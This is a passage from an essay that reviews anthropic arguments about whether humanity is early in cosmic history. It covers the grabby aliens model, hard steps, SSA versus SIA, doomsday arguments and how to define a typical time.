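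| Type of star | Share of all stars | Share of observers today | Share of observers across all time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun-like | 7% | 29% | 0.056% |
| Orange dwarf | 12% | 20% | 0.39% |
| Red dwarf | 77% | 51% | over 99% |

They conclude that, across all time, our having a Sun-like star is a fluke of about 1 in 100, no stranger than having red hair. Their own figures give 1 in 1,800. They got 1 in 100 by dividing each star type's share of observers by its share of stars. That compares the chance that a particular Sun-like star has observers with the chance that a particular red dwarf does, but the self-sampling assumption is about the chance that a particular observer has a Sun-like star. But 1 in 1,800 is too extreme, because they gave every red dwarf the lifetime of the smallest ones.

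An unlikely position is evidence only if some other hypothesis makes it more likely. The obvious one here is that red dwarfs are bad places for observers. Planets in their habitable zones probably keep one side permanently facing the star, and the star's flares and hot early phase could strip away their air or water. If no observers live around red dwarfs, then by the figures from Haqq-Misra and colleagues, Sun-like stars have 13% of all observers, which makes our position more than 200 times as likely. They favour this explanation but don't consider it established, since recent climate models suggest that an atmosphere can survive on a planet with a permanent night side.

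They also consider the possibility that observers like us exist for only a small part of the habitable future. They discuss Haussler's proposal that civilisations will soon link up across the galaxy and change so much that they leave our reference class, and point out that extinction would explain our early date just as well.

### Adding the hard steps

Hanson and colleagues argue that most earlier calculations understate how early we are because they leave out the hard steps. With n hard steps, a planet's chance of producing a civilisation rises as the nth power of the time available. If there is one hard step, a planet that stays habitable for a trillion years is 100 times as likely to produce a civilisation as one that stays habitable for 10 billion. If there are six, it is a trillion times as likely.

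Their calculation of when civilisations arrive goes like this:

1. Stars suitable for life form at a rate that peaks 12 billion years after the Big Bang and then declines.
2. Each star's planet has a habitable lifetime, drawn from the distribution of star lifetimes but with an upper limit.
3. Until that lifetime runs out, the chance that the planet produces a civilisation in a given year is proportional to its age to the power n − 1.
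4. Adding this up over all planets gives the spread of arrival dates, and they look up where today, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, falls within it.

They repeated this for several rates of star formation, with and without a penalty on small stars. The table gives the upper limit on the share of advanced life that has already appeared.

| Hard steps | Longest habitable lifetime of any planet | Already arrived, at most |
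|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 billion years | 10.6% |
| 3 | 15 billion years | 10% |
| 2 | 20 billion years | 12.4% |
| 2 or more | over a trillion years | 1% |

The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that over 99% of advanced life arrives after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. This is a little too strong, because with six steps and a 10-billion-year limit the share still to come could be as low as about 90%. But the general conclusion is hard to avoid without assuming that long-lived planets are almost entirely unsuitable for advanced life. Even if a star with a tenth of the Sun's mass were a thousand times less suitable, that wouldn't cancel its trillionfold advantage.

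### Expanding civilisations as a deadline

Hanson and colleagues propose that we aren't early, because civilisations like ours will not be able to arise in the trillions of years ahead. They define an expanding ("grabby") civilisation as one that spreads at a constant speed, visibly changes the space it occupies, and lasts until another such civilisation displaces it. No civilisation like ours can arise inside that space. If expanding civilisations fill the universe over the next several billion years, any civilisation that arises independently must do so before then. A red dwarf's 10-trillion-year life then gives its planets hardly any advantage over ours.

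The model has three parameters, and they estimate each from something we can observe.

1. *How steeply the number of starts rises with time.* They assume that the chance of an expanding civilisation having started in a given region grows as a power of the age of the universe. From the history of the Earth they take 6 as the middle estimate and 3 to 12 as the plausible range.
2. *The time scale.* They assume that our date is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of dates at which expanding civilisations start. We might never become one, but they think that our date is still informative. Their comparison is with someone on a strange planet who judges from how things bounce that they could jump 1.3 metres, and infers that the gravity is like that of Mars, without having to jump.
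3. *The speed of expansion.* We see no region that an expanding civilisation has altered. If they spread slowly, such regions should look larger than the Moon in our sky. If they spread at nearly the speed of light, they would reach any given place soon after their light did, so most people who are still around to look would see nothing. Speeds below a third of the speed of light fit the empty sky badly, and Hanson and colleagues conclude that the true speed is more than half.

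The third estimate fails if expanding civilisations change their surroundings too subtly for our telescopes to have detected the changes. Hanson and colleagues accept this and suggest that astronomers look for large, faint circular arcs in the sky where altered and unaltered space meet.

From these inputs, they estimate that expanding civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume, that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. In a scenario with a power of 6 and expansion at half the speed of light, the middle half of expanding civilisations start between 15.3 and 21.2 billion years after the Big Bang. We would still be in the earliest quarter, but that is much less surprising than being in the first 0.1%.

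### Long head starts, far away

The model implies that some civilisations started billions of years before us. If the total number of starts grows as the sixth power of time, the expanding civilisations that exist now began about 2 billion years ago on average, which is a seventh of the universe's age. The average is 1.1 billion years for a power of 12 and 3.5 billion for a power of 3. These are slight underestimates, because civilisations that expand early stop some later ones from starting.

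No expanding civilisation can be near us. If one had started in our galaxy a billion years ago, it would have taken over the Earth long before humans evolved. We don't see any further away either, so none can have started close enough for its light to have reached us. Ignoring the expansion of space, a civilisation with a lead of 2 billion years must therefore have started more than 2 billion light years away. If it spreads at half the speed of light, it will take at least another 2 billion years to reach us. So the longer a civilisation's lead, the further away it must be, and we can't use the average lead of expanding civilisations to estimate the lead of one we might hear from.

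Aaronson, in *Once we can see them, it's too late*, explains why there would be little time between our detecting an expanding civilisation and its arrival. This applies if the civilisation expands at close to the speed of light. At half that speed, we would see it coming for as long as its first light had taken to reach us, which could be billions of years.

Any other civilisation in our galaxy would have to be one that hasn't expanded. The billion-year lead that Norris expected would have given it plenty of time to expand, so either expansion is very rare or something prevents it. Hanson and colleagues calculate that, with a power of 6, we should expect one other civilisation to have existed at some point in our galaxy's past only if more than 10,000 civilisations stay quiet for each one that expands. Assuming quiet civilisations last a million years, we should expect one to be active in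 the galaxy now only if the ratio is more than 10 million.

Some readers took this to mean that our chance of expanding is below one in 10,000. In *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, Hanson points out that the paper doesn't estimate that chance. If our galaxy has never had another civilisation, the ratio is probably no more than about 10,000, and our chance could be high.

Hard steps also affect how far ahead of us quiet civilisations are. If some planets stay habitable for more than about 20 billion years and there are more than four hard steps, fewer than 10% of the civilisations that have arisen by now should have a star as young as the Sun. Most would have developed on older planets, although we can't infer from that alone when they appeared.

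### Whether the future can explain our date

Events billions of years from now can't have caused us to appear when we did. A defender of the argument can accept this and make the weaker claim that our early date is evidence for a coming deadline, because the date would be less surprising if there were one. Suppose that some large region will produce 1,000 civilisations if there is a deadline and a million if there isn't, and treat ourselves as a random pick from whichever set exists. We are certain to be among the first 1,000 if there is a deadline, but have only a one in 1,000 chance of being among them if there isn't. Finding ourselves among the first 1,000 would therefore favour the deadline by 1,000 to 1.

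This calculation requires us to know which stars will have habitable planets and for how long without knowing that we live 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, which no human has ever done. We need the facts about planets to estimate how many civilisations to expect. But anyone who knows the date is already certain of being early, whether or not there is a deadline, so the date can't favour either hypothesis.

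The philosopher Dennis Dieks raised this problem in 2007 against the doomsday argument, which has the same structure. That argument treats each of us as a random pick from all humans who will ever be born and concludes that humanity will probably end fairly soon, because otherwise we would be among the very first humans.

We also need a prior for the deadline, and it has to be that of someone who doesn't know when they live. We can't simply use our own opinion, because we formed it knowing when we live. If the right prior is a million to one against the deadline, evidence that favours it by a factor of 1,000 still leaves the odds at 1,000 to one against.

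There are reasons to give the hypothesis a low prior probability. It requires some civilisations to expand fast, last for billions of years, visibly change their surroundings and prevent others from arising, and it requires the number of starts to follow a power law. If any one of these is impossible, the hypothesis is false. Dangerous technology might destroy every civilisation before it can spread, or those that spread might keep a low profile to avoid provoking others that are doing the same. But the hypothesis doesn't need most civilisations to expand visibly, because a few that do would be enough to fill the universe.

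The argument reverses if we could also have been members of an expanding civilisation. Aaronson thinks there would be trillions of times as many sentient experiences inside the expanding regions as outside. If so, and if we could have been any of those observers, our chance of being outside is about one in a trillion. Without expanding civilisations, our chance of being this early is about one in 1,000, using the 0.1% from Loeb and colleagues. Our position is then about a billion times more likely without expanding civilisations, which is evidence against them.

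Barta (2023), in *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*, sets out the same objection premise by premise. One could avoid it by excluding members of expanding civilisations from the reference class, because we know that we aren't among them. But we also know that we don't live around a red dwarf. If that justifies excluding observers around red dwarfs too, we no longer seem early, and there is nothing left to explain.

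Barta considers other ways to avoid the objection and finds drawbacks in all of them. Expanding civilisations might contain almost no observers, if they consist of automatic probes or machines without consciousness. They might also destroy everything in their path. Hanson and colleagues allow for a civilisation that triggers a collapse of the vacuum, which would spread at the speed of light and leave nobody behind it. The objection would then fail, but only under an unusually bleak version of the hypothesis.

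### Few steps, short lifetimes or a deadline

According to Aaronson, Hanson takes it as given that we live outside any expanding civilisation and tries to explain our other circumstances. This is reasonable if we sample civilisations that arise independently, because they all start outside. If we sample individual observers, being outside is itself surprising, and the argument leaves that out.

Hanson's best reply, in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, avoids part of this dispute. He is responding to Tristan Cook, who had rebuilt the model and disagreed with its conclusion. Hanson argues that anyone who rejects the deadline must accept either that there were very few hard steps or that no planet stays habitable for very long.

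Cook used an example in which all planets form at the same time, and half stay habitable for 5 billion years and half for 100 billion. Humans appeared on one of them after 4.5 billion years. Starting with every number of hard steps equally likely, he found that a single step was by far the most probable. Hanson replies that this is the same puzzle, since without a deadline our early arrival forces the estimated number of steps down.

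The table extends the example by showing how well each combination predicts a civilisation appearing at 4.5 billion years. The scores are relative to one step with no deadline, which is set to 1. Any deadline falls when the planets are 5.5 billion years old.

| Hard steps | Long-lived planets, no deadline | Long-lived planets, deadline | Only short-lived planets habitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
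| 2 | 0.09 | 17 | 19 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 22 | 26 |
| 6 | 0.000001 | 27 | 37 |

Hanson is right that our date is extremely surprising without a deadline if there were six hard steps and long-lived planets are habitable. But the last two columns are almost the same, so our date gives no reason to prefer a deadline to the simpler idea that long-lived planets are uninhabitable. Hanson admits that even with a deadline, a mild preference for shorter lifetimes remains, which he estimates at a factor of ten for every hundredfold reduction in the longest habitable lifetime.

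The choice between them therefore depends on other evidence, mainly about red dwarfs. Kipping favours the view that red dwarfs can't support creatures like us, that there may have been no hard steps, and that civilisations like ours almost never expand. Hanson replies that many planets are covered in ocean, where flares and a permanent night side matter much less. He also objects that if intelligence is common among the roughly 10²⁴ stars of the observable universe, the chance that a civilisation expands must be tiny for us to see none. He finds that hard to believe because living things are under pressure to spread.

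If Mills and colleagues are right that there were no hard steps, most of the puzzle disappears. A red dwarf's extra trillions of years would not produce extra civilisations. If planets also take similar times to become ready, we would be among roughly the first 8% of civilisations, which is early but not so early that we need a deadline to explain it.

Telescopes could help to settle whether planets around red dwarfs can support life. Loeb and colleagues suggest looking in the atmospheres of such planets for oxygen together with methane, a combination that living things produce. Finding life on a planet of Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun and 12% as massive, would be strong evidence that small stars can support it. It would then be much harder to argue that we exist now, rather than much later, because planets around long-lived stars are uninhabitable, although life on them might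 still never become intelligent.

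## Counting observers instead of civilisations

Aaronson's objection to the deadline argument was that expanding civilisations would contain nearly all observers, so we should have expected to be in one. The same reasoning applies to any civilisation that lasts long and grows large. Whitmire concluded from our youth as a technological species that such species usually die young, but he counted each species once. Counting individuals instead makes his argument much stronger, because old civilisations may also be populous.

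In the galaxy described earlier, 99% of civilisations last 1,000 years and 1% last 10 million. Suppose the long-lived ones spread to other stars after their first century of radio and from then on have a million times as many people as the others. A second galaxy has equally many civilisations, but none lasts more than 1,000 years. We don't know which galaxy we live in, but we start out 99.9% sure that it is the one with long-lived civilisations.

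1. Every civilisation has one first century of radio, so both galaxies contain the same number of people who live in such a century.
2. If all civilisations die young, that century is a tenth of each civilisation's history, and a random person has a 1 in 10 chance of living in it.
3. If 1% live long and spread, the average civilisation contains 100 million times as many people, so the chance falls to one in a billion.
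4. Under SSA, with everybody in the reference class, finding ourselves in the first century favours the galaxy of short-lived civilisations by 100 million to 1.

| | All die young | 1% live long and spread |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Chance that a random person lives in a first century | 1 in 10 | 1 in a billion |
| After learning that we do, under SSA alone | 99.999% | 0.001% |
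| After learning that we do, with SIA added | 0.1% | 99.9% |

When we counted civilisations, our age favoured the short-lived galaxy by only about 100 to 1. The populous galaxy has 100 million times as many people, so SIA first multiplies its weight by 100 million. Updating on our age then restores the starting probabilities.

### Olum's conflict

In *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation*, the physicist Olum estimates how unlikely a random observer would be to belong to a civilisation as small as ours. Our galaxy has about 100 billion stars. If 1% of them have a planet worth settling, and each such planet holds as many people as the Earth, a civilisation that filled the galaxy would have 10¹⁹ members, compared with our 10¹⁰. Older civilisations could have had time to do this, because filling a galaxy should take much less than a billion years and some stars like the Sun are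 billions of years older than it is. Even if 90% of the civilisations that exist now are as small as ours and 10% have filled a galaxy, only one individual in 100 million belongs to a small one.

The mismatch could easily be larger. Some civilisations might fill ten million galaxies, or capture most of their stars' light instead of the billionth or so that falls on an Earth-like planet. Olum puts the share of observers in civilisations like ours at one in a billion or less, and physicists would reject a theory that gave their observations such a low probability.

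Olum considers ten possible solutions and finds problems with nearly all of them. One is to treat ourselves as a random civilisation instead of a random individual. In reply, he asks you to imagine a letter inviting you to join an experiment, in which you will be in a group of either 10 or 1,000 people, with equally many groups of each size. You should be 99% sure that you will be in a large group, and talking it over with the other members afterwards wouldn't change that. But the analogy assumes that the participants existed before anyone put them into groups, and nobody assigned us to a civilisation in that way.

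Another response is that members of large civilisations no longer wonder about this question, so we should compare ourselves only with people who do. Olum objects that this would undermine ordinary science. When he wrote, physicists had not yet found the Higgs particle, and they took this as evidence that it was heavy, because most civilisations that ran such experiments would have found a light one. If we left out every civilisation that had stopped wondering about the Higgs, we could learn nothing from not finding it.

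His objection works against a reference class of people who still wonder, but not against a class of people at our stage of development. Among civilisations that have run the same experiments as we have, some found the particle and others didn't. We could therefore leave galaxy-wide civilisations out of the reference class and still do physics.

If we keep everybody in the class, hardly any civilisations can become large. Olum thinks this could happen if there were several obstacles, each stopping 90% of the civilisations that reached it. Civilisations would perhaps have to survive nuclear weapons, survive nanotechnology, still consist of separate individuals, and then choose to settle the galaxy. Nine such obstacles would leave one civilisation in a billion. He calls this somewhat of a stretch but perhaps the best explanation available. *Too Early?* connects his problem with the Fermi paradox,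 the question of why we see no other civilisations if they are common. Obstacles this severe would answer both.

### Birth ranks and universal doom

The traditional doomsday argument is that humanity will probably end fairly soon, given our birth rank (the number of people born before us, about 100 billion).

Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin, in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, argue that this conclusion holds for civilisations in general but not for us. They start from the theory of inflation, which implies an infinite universe containing civilisations of every possible kind. Each civilisation that reaches 100 billion births has exactly one person with that birth rank. If one in ten of these civilisations becomes long-lived, one in ten of the people with that rank live in a civilisation that will become long-lived. So if we know how common long-lived civilisations are, we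 learn nothing more about our own prospects from our rank.

If we don't know how common long-lived civilisations are, our birth rank is evidence that they are rare, because a universe full of them would contain vastly more people with higher ranks. Knobe and colleagues call this "universal doomsday". The argument raises the probability only of causes of extinction that affect civilisations everywhere. An asteroid that happens to be heading for the Earth is no more likely than we would otherwise think. But we should raise our estimate of how many asteroids a typical solar system has, since a high number would shorten the lives of all civilisations.

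This makes universal doomsday mainly an argument about other civilisations. If it is right, few of them live long enough to get far ahead of us. Knobe and colleagues accept that SIA would cancel the whole argument, but set SIA aside because it is controversial.

Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, claims that a version of the doomsday argument survives SIA. He imagines urns with different numbers of balls, numbered from 1 upwards in each urn. All the balls are poured together, and one with the number r is drawn. The urns stand for civilisations, the balls for observers and r for birth rank. The probability that the ball came from an urn of N balls is proportional to 1/N² when N is at least r, which is Gott's rule with births in place of years. If births continue at about 140 million a year, this rule gives humanity a 13% chance of dying out this century and an even chance of lasting another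 700 years.

Simpson reasons that SIA favours universes with more observers in total, but that a large total can come from many small civilisations as easily as from a few large ones. SIA would then not change how large we expect civilisations to be. That conclusion holds only if universes with larger civilisations have proportionally fewer of them.

It seems more natural to assume that the number of civilisations depends on planets and biology, not on the size they later reach. Universes with larger civilisations then contain more observers, so SIA gives those universes more weight, which cancels the penalty on large sizes. Simpson's 1/N² becomes 1/N, which is the starting assumption with sizes below r removed. Caves made the same correction to Gott's rule.

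Simpson also points out that a typical individual does not live in a typical group. When he wrote, the median country by population was Slovakia, with 5.4 million people, but the median person lived in Pakistan, with 192 million. He tried three distributions of civilisation size, each chosen so that the median observer belongs to a civilisation of 7 billion. In all three, the median civilisation has fewer than a million members, and at most about one in 1,000 is larger than ours. He expects such small populations to develop technology much more slowly.

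Olum and Simpson both treat us as random observers. Olum starts from how large civilisations could become and is surprised that ours is so small, while Simpson starts from our size and infers that most others are smaller. On either argument, civilisations far ahead of us would be a tiny minority.

### How many civilisations SIA implies

SIA removes the penalty on populous civilisations, but it adds a preference for universes with many civilisations like ours. Finnveden (2019), in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, illustrates what happens when we combine this preference with the fact that nobody has colonised our galaxy. The observable universe has about 10²² stars. Suppose that civilisations arise at one of three rates:

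- *One per 10¹⁰ stars.* There would be a trillion in the observable universe, and at least one would almost certainly have reached us by now.
- *One per 10²⁰ stars.* There would be about 100, and it would not be surprising if none had reached us.
- *One per 10³⁰ stars.* We would almost certainly be alone.

The empty galaxy rules out the highest rate. Under SIA, one civilisation per 10²⁰ stars is ten billion times as likely as one per 10³⁰, because it produces ten billion times as many civilisations in our position. The estimated rate is therefore about as high as the evidence allows.

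Finnveden's full calculation assumes probes that travel at 80% of the speed of light. About 1.7 × 10¹⁶ Earth-like planets were close enough and old enough for a civilisation from one of them to have reached us. The median estimate is that each planet had a chance of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ of producing a civilisation that spread between galaxies, so we would expect 0.7 such civilisations to have reached us. If humans set out now, others would on average already hold 95% of the space we could reach. If we stayed at home, they would eventually take about two thirds of the rest.

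Olson's *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* derives how many expanding civilisations we should be able to see:

1. Let α be the rate at which expanding civilisations appear. Nobody knows its size, so the prior is proportional to 1/α, the same form that Gott used for lifetimes.
2. SIA multiplies this by the number of young civilisations in our position. If a fixed share of young civilisations go on to expand, that number is proportional to α times the fraction of space that is still empty, e^(−αv³s). Here v is the speed of expansion as a fraction of the speed of light, and s depends on how many planets have formed and when.
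3. The two factors of α cancel, so the posterior is proportional to e^(−αv³s), and the average α is 1/(v³s).
4. We can see a civilisation if its light has reached us but its ships have not. The expected number is α × s × (1 − v³), which averages 1/v³ − 1.

The probability that at least one is visible is 1 − v³. If civilisations expand at half the speed of light, we should expect to see seven, with an 87.5% chance of seeing at least one. At 80% of the speed of light, we should expect to see about one, with a 49% chance of seeing at least one. At 90% of the speed of light, that chance is 27%.

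Nobody has seen an expanding civilisation. This might be because they spread very fast or because our telescopes can't recognise them, but Olson thinks the argument's weakest assumption is SIA. Even if a complete survey found none, the same model implies that civilisations expanding at half the speed of light would eventually fill about 95% of the universe.

### Slow ships and late filters

Olson and Ord's *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (2021) uses the same model to estimate the speed of expansion and the chance that a civilisation like ours will ever expand. Under SIA, we should divide the prior probability of each speed v by v³, because slow expansion leaves more room for civilisations like ours to arise. Someone who initially thinks maximum speeds of 10% and 90% of the speed of light are equally likely should end up 99.9% sure of the lower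 one.

Looking for expanding civilisations and finding none shifts the odds back towards faster expansion. Slow civilisations would be numerous and their light would reach us long before they did, so we would expect to see some. If a survey could detect every expanding civilisation whose light had reached us, finding none would cancel the SIA shift completely. Finding none in a survey that could detect only one in 100 would still cut the odds in favour of the lower speed from 729 to 1 to about 67 to 1. Olson and Ord don't estimate what fraction existing surveys would have detected. They suggest a test of SIA on Earth instead. If it becomes clear that very fast spacecraft are practical, something is wrong with either SIA or their model.

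They find a similar effect on the chance q that a civilisation at our stage goes on to expand. SIA divides the prior probability of each value of q by that value. If we are initially undecided between one in ten and one in 10,000, the lower figure ends up 1,000 times as likely. The same happens to the chance of clearing each independent hurdle that every civilisation faces, including survival. Only our own expansion would reverse this result, and no sky survey can change it. People who adopt SIA to escape the doomsday argument therefore face another doomsday argument, which the researcher Katja Grace described in 2010.

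This pessimism depends on expansion. If expansion is impossible, or no civilisation ever chooses it, Olson and Ord's model leaves the prior probabilities unchanged. A civilisation that stays around one star for a billion years takes no room from other civilisations, so SIA doesn't count against it, whereas SSA with a wide reference class does, because so many people would live in it. Under SIA, our nearest neighbours could therefore be very old if they never expanded beyond their own star.

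### One model under both rules

Cook applied both rules to a single model of expanding civilisations in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*. The table gives the resulting probability that we are alone, meaning that no expanding civilisation arises in the observable universe. The columns are three priors with different assumptions about how many hard steps life must complete.

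| Rule | Few hard steps | Middle prior | Many hard steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| SSA, counting only civilisations that haven't expanded | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| SSA, counting all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |

Switching from SIA to SSA has a far larger effect than changing the number of hard steps. Surprisingly, SSA gives similar results whether or not the reference class includes the members of expanding civilisations.

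The SSA figures depend on whether planets can stay habitable for much longer than the Earth. In one test, Cook started with a 0.3% chance that no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years. Applying SSA raised this to 55%, without any new information about such planets, because our early date would be less surprising if they didn't exist. If we were certain that long-lived planets could support advanced life, SSA would favour expanding civilisations, as Hanson and colleagues concluded.

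Cook also argues that Hanson and colleagues change their reference class. To estimate the number of hard steps, they compare us with civilisations on planets habitable for about as long as the Earth, which gives several steps. To show that we are early, they compare us with civilisations on all planets. We are not especially early compared only with civilisations on Earth-like planets, since star formation will fade within tens of billions of years. If we compare ourselves with civilisations on all planets, our date is evidence for very few hard steps or for no long-lived planets. Cook is right that we must use the same class throughout, but this doesn't refute the deadline, which would also make our date less surprising.

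Cook prefers not to choose between SIA and SSA. Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory is about what to do instead of what to believe. You keep your original probabilities but take into account that anyone with the same evidence will make the same choice. If you want to maximise total welfare, worlds with many copies of you matter more, because your choice has more effect there. You then act almost as if you accepted SIA, and give a weight of only 0.2% to being alone. If you care about average welfare, the weight is 89% under the middle prior.

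These weights are for making bets and can change with what is at stake. If Cook assumes that expanding civilisations are very likely to fight over space, someone who cares about total welfare should act as if there were none. If Cook instead assumes that they could gain enough by trading with each other, someone who cares about average welfare should act as if there were many. Two people could agree on every probability and still act on different assumptions about aliens. The weights may be useful for planning, but they can't be used to work out how old other civilisations are.

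### What each rule costs

SSA with a wide reference class leads to conclusions that are hard to accept. Lacki argues that it leads to solipsism, the belief that one is the only being in the world. SSA penalises a theory in proportion to the number of distinguishable observers in it, so it most favours the theory that only you exist. The penalties can exceed a factor of 10⁴⁰. If we discovered a galaxy-spanning society and thought there was even a one in a billion chance that the data were fake, under SSA we would have to conclude that scientists were in a worldwide conspiracy.

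Simpson thinks having many possible classes is harmless. He was born at about 56 degrees north, and he could rank himself by latitude among Scots, Europeans or all humans. Each ranking gives a reasonable guess at the size of that group. His one condition is that we must not choose the boundary of a class because it is close to us. For example, the small number of people born since the invention of nuclear weapons isn't evidence that the world is about to end.

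His condition also casts doubt on counting our age from the first radio, since we chose that starting point partly because it is recent. His examples concern groups that we know exist, whereas the choice of class matters most when the hypotheses differ on who else exists.

Bostrom illustrated a problem with SIA with the story of the Presumptuous Philosopher. Physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between the two remaining theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. The philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes the theory with more observers a trillion times as likely. Even if the experiment favoured the other theory by a million to one, the philosopher would still be almost certain that the theory with more observers was true.

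*Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* applies SIA to a real case, panspermia, which is the spread of life from one planet to another. If life can spread between stars, the universe might have a billion times as many civilisations as it otherwise would, so SIA makes it likely that life can do so, however rarely it starts from scratch. Our galaxy should then have many planets with life, which makes it more puzzling that we have found no other civilisations.

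Olson's result shows the same overconfidence in a milder form. However many orders of magnitude the prior for α covers, SIA narrows the range to about three, and the details of cosmology don't affect the answer. Lacki objects that nobody starts out believing that a future in which humans fill the galaxy is 10²⁰ times as likely as extinction by 2100, and then returns to even odds on learning the current date.

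### Evidence without a random draw

Lacki proposes a theory, called Fine Graining with Auxiliary Indexicals, in which only physical facts can directly raise or lower the probability of a physical theory. This rules out direct tests based on facts about who, where or when we are, which philosophers call indexical facts. For example, "I live in the first century of radio" is an indexical fact, while "this planet built its first radio in year X" is a physical fact that anyone could state.

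The theory has two parts. The "fine graining" splits each theory being tested into versions, one for each specific way events could turn out. Suppose a theory implies that 99 laboratories in 100 will get a positive result. Any given laboratory then gets one in 99% of the versions, so a negative result in ours is evidence against the theory, even if we don't treat ourselves as random observers. The "auxiliary indexicals" cover uncertainty about our own position. For each place we might be, we work out what we ought to believe about physics if we were there, then average the answers, weighting each place by how likely we are to be in it. Learning more about where we are changes the weights.

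In the two galaxies at the start of this section, every civilisation goes through a first century of radio, so both theories imply that people will live in that century and notice that they do. On Lacki's approach, the fact that we live in our first century of radio therefore doesn't favour either theory. But an alien who picked a civilisation at random and found that it was a century old would have learned a physical fact about the sample, and could reasonably conclude that civilisations tend to be short-lived.

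Full non-indexical conditioning, which Radford Neal proposes in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, leads to the same conclusion about the two galaxies. It compares theories by the probability each gives that someone exists with exactly your memories and observations. That probability is tiny, but it rises in proportion to the number of civilisations in which such a person could appear. Both galaxies have the same number of civilisations in their first century, so your existence doesn't favour either. The method doesn't require choosing a reference class, and Neal concludes that Olum's paradox does not arise.

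The method still favours a universe with more civilisations like ours, so in most cases it agrees with SIA. Simpson objects to inferring a large population from detailed memories, and compares it to a lottery. If all you know is that a particular set of six numbers came up at some point, you can't conclude that there have been many draws, because nobody picked out those numbers beforehand. Neal's reasoning doesn't involve picking out numbers before or after the draw. It uses only the fact that a person with your memories exists, which is more likely if there are more chances for one to appear.

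Neal's method has more trouble in an infinite universe like the one Knobe and colleagues describe. Somebody with exactly your memories is then certain to exist under any theory that allows such a person, so your existence no longer favours theories with more civilisations. Without a further assumption about which observer we are likely to be, no other observation could help us choose between theories either, because however unlikely a theory makes an experimental result, somebody somewhere will see it and remember it. This is why Olum refused to give up anthropic reasoning altogether.

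## Whether a random moment in cosmic history is well defined

If the future is endless, it is hard to say what a random moment is, just as it is hard to say what a random observer is in an infinite universe. Gott's rule, the steady-state formulas and the claim that humanity is early all treat some date as randomly chosen from a longer period. Ćirković and Balbi (2019), in *Copernicanism and the Typicality in Time*, argue that we can say what a typical place in the universe is but not what a typical time is.

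### Typical places and typical times

On large scales the universe looks much the same everywhere, so the average over a big enough volume represents the whole. A place is typical in some respect if its value is close to that average. Astronomers can check such claims, for example by surveying other stars to find out whether the Sun is typical.

The universe evolves, and cosmologists have no principle that tells them what to expect at a typical time. In 1948 Bondi and Gold proposed that the universe looks the same at all times as well as in all places. If they had been right, the average of any quantity over time would equal its value today, apart from local fluctuations.

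Ćirković and Balbi use star formation to show the problem with averaging over all of time. The average rate up to a given date is the total star formation so far divided by the number of years. Galaxies eventually run out of gas, so the total stops growing, and the average falls to zero as the date moves further into the future. In a sample of 61 nearby spiral galaxies, most would use up their gas in less than three billion years at their present rates of star formation. The typical time hardly changed when Ćirković and Balbi accounted for gas returned by stars, gas falling in from outside, and a minimum density for star formation. We live while stars are still forming, so by this standard we live at an untypical time.

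The zero is less significant than it sounds, because anything that begins and ends averages zero over an endless future. The number of living humans does too, yet nobody should be surprised to find themselves alive. If the question is when a typical observer lives, moments without observers don't count. Ćirković and Balbi reply that we can't restrict observers to the era of star formation, because red dwarfs may support life for trillions of years after it ends. They are right, but red dwarfs also burn out, so including them makes the period with observers longer, not endless.

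Their point about future civilisations is harder to answer. Advanced civilisations might rearrange matter on a large scale and keep observers alive long after the last star has died. The deadline that Hanson and colleagues propose would be another effect of advanced civilisations. We can't average over the far future without guessing what its inhabitants will do. Ćirković and Balbi compare judging cosmic history from what we have seen so far to leaving a football match at half-time because the score seems typical enough, except that we may have seen only 10⁻⁸⁰ of the match.

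They do allow the more limited question of whether we are typical of the era in which stars shine, or of some part of it, if we also know how the conditions for life changed during that time. I think they go too far in rejecting Gott's rule along with the broader claims. A civilisation's lifetime, if finite, has a middle half whatever happens to the universe afterwards. Objections about selection and priors are much stronger arguments against the rule.

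### Choosing a clock

Even if we agree on a period, we have to decide how to measure time within it. Shimon (2022), in *Elucidation of 'Cosmic Coincidence'*, points out that a moment picked at random on one clock is not random on another. Cosmologists often use conformal time, in which a year counts for less the more the universe has expanded. Because the expansion is accelerating, the endless future adds up to a finite amount of conformal time. Past and future together come to about 61 billion years, of which 45 billion, or 74%, have passed, whereas in ordinary time we are at the very beginning of an endless history.

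Shimon prefers conformal time partly because it makes our position unremarkable. But he notes that we can always construct a clock on which any given distribution of observers is uniform, so our looking typical on some clock is not a reason to use it.

Whether we are early depends heavily on whether we pick moments evenly in ordinary time or in conformal time. About 99% of the remaining conformal time will pass in the next 80 billion ordinary years. By then, a star formed today with a quarter of the Sun's mass would still have over 90% of its life ahead of it. If we pick moments evenly in conformal time, the trillions of years in which red dwarfs shine hardly count, and our early date needs no explanation. But people on a red dwarf's planet would live just as long if distant galaxies were moving apart faster, so ordinary time seems better for counting observers.

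The choice of clock rarely matters for a single civilisation. The universe expands by less than one part in a million in 10,000 years, so a random moment in a 10,000-year history is almost exactly the same on either clock.

### A limited period with a known birth rate

To estimate the ages of the civilisations that exist now, we don't need a random moment at all. Let b(a) be the number of civilisations that started per year, a years ago, and let S(a) be the share of civilisations that last at least a years. The expected number of existing civilisations of age a is then

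b(a) × S(a) per year of age.

This formula does not depend on the future, and it depends on the past only as far back as the longest civilisation lifetime. In the galaxy where 99% of civilisations die young, that lifetime is 10 million years. If the birth rate halves every 5 billion years, it changes by only about 0.14% in that time, so the steady-state result is almost exactly right.

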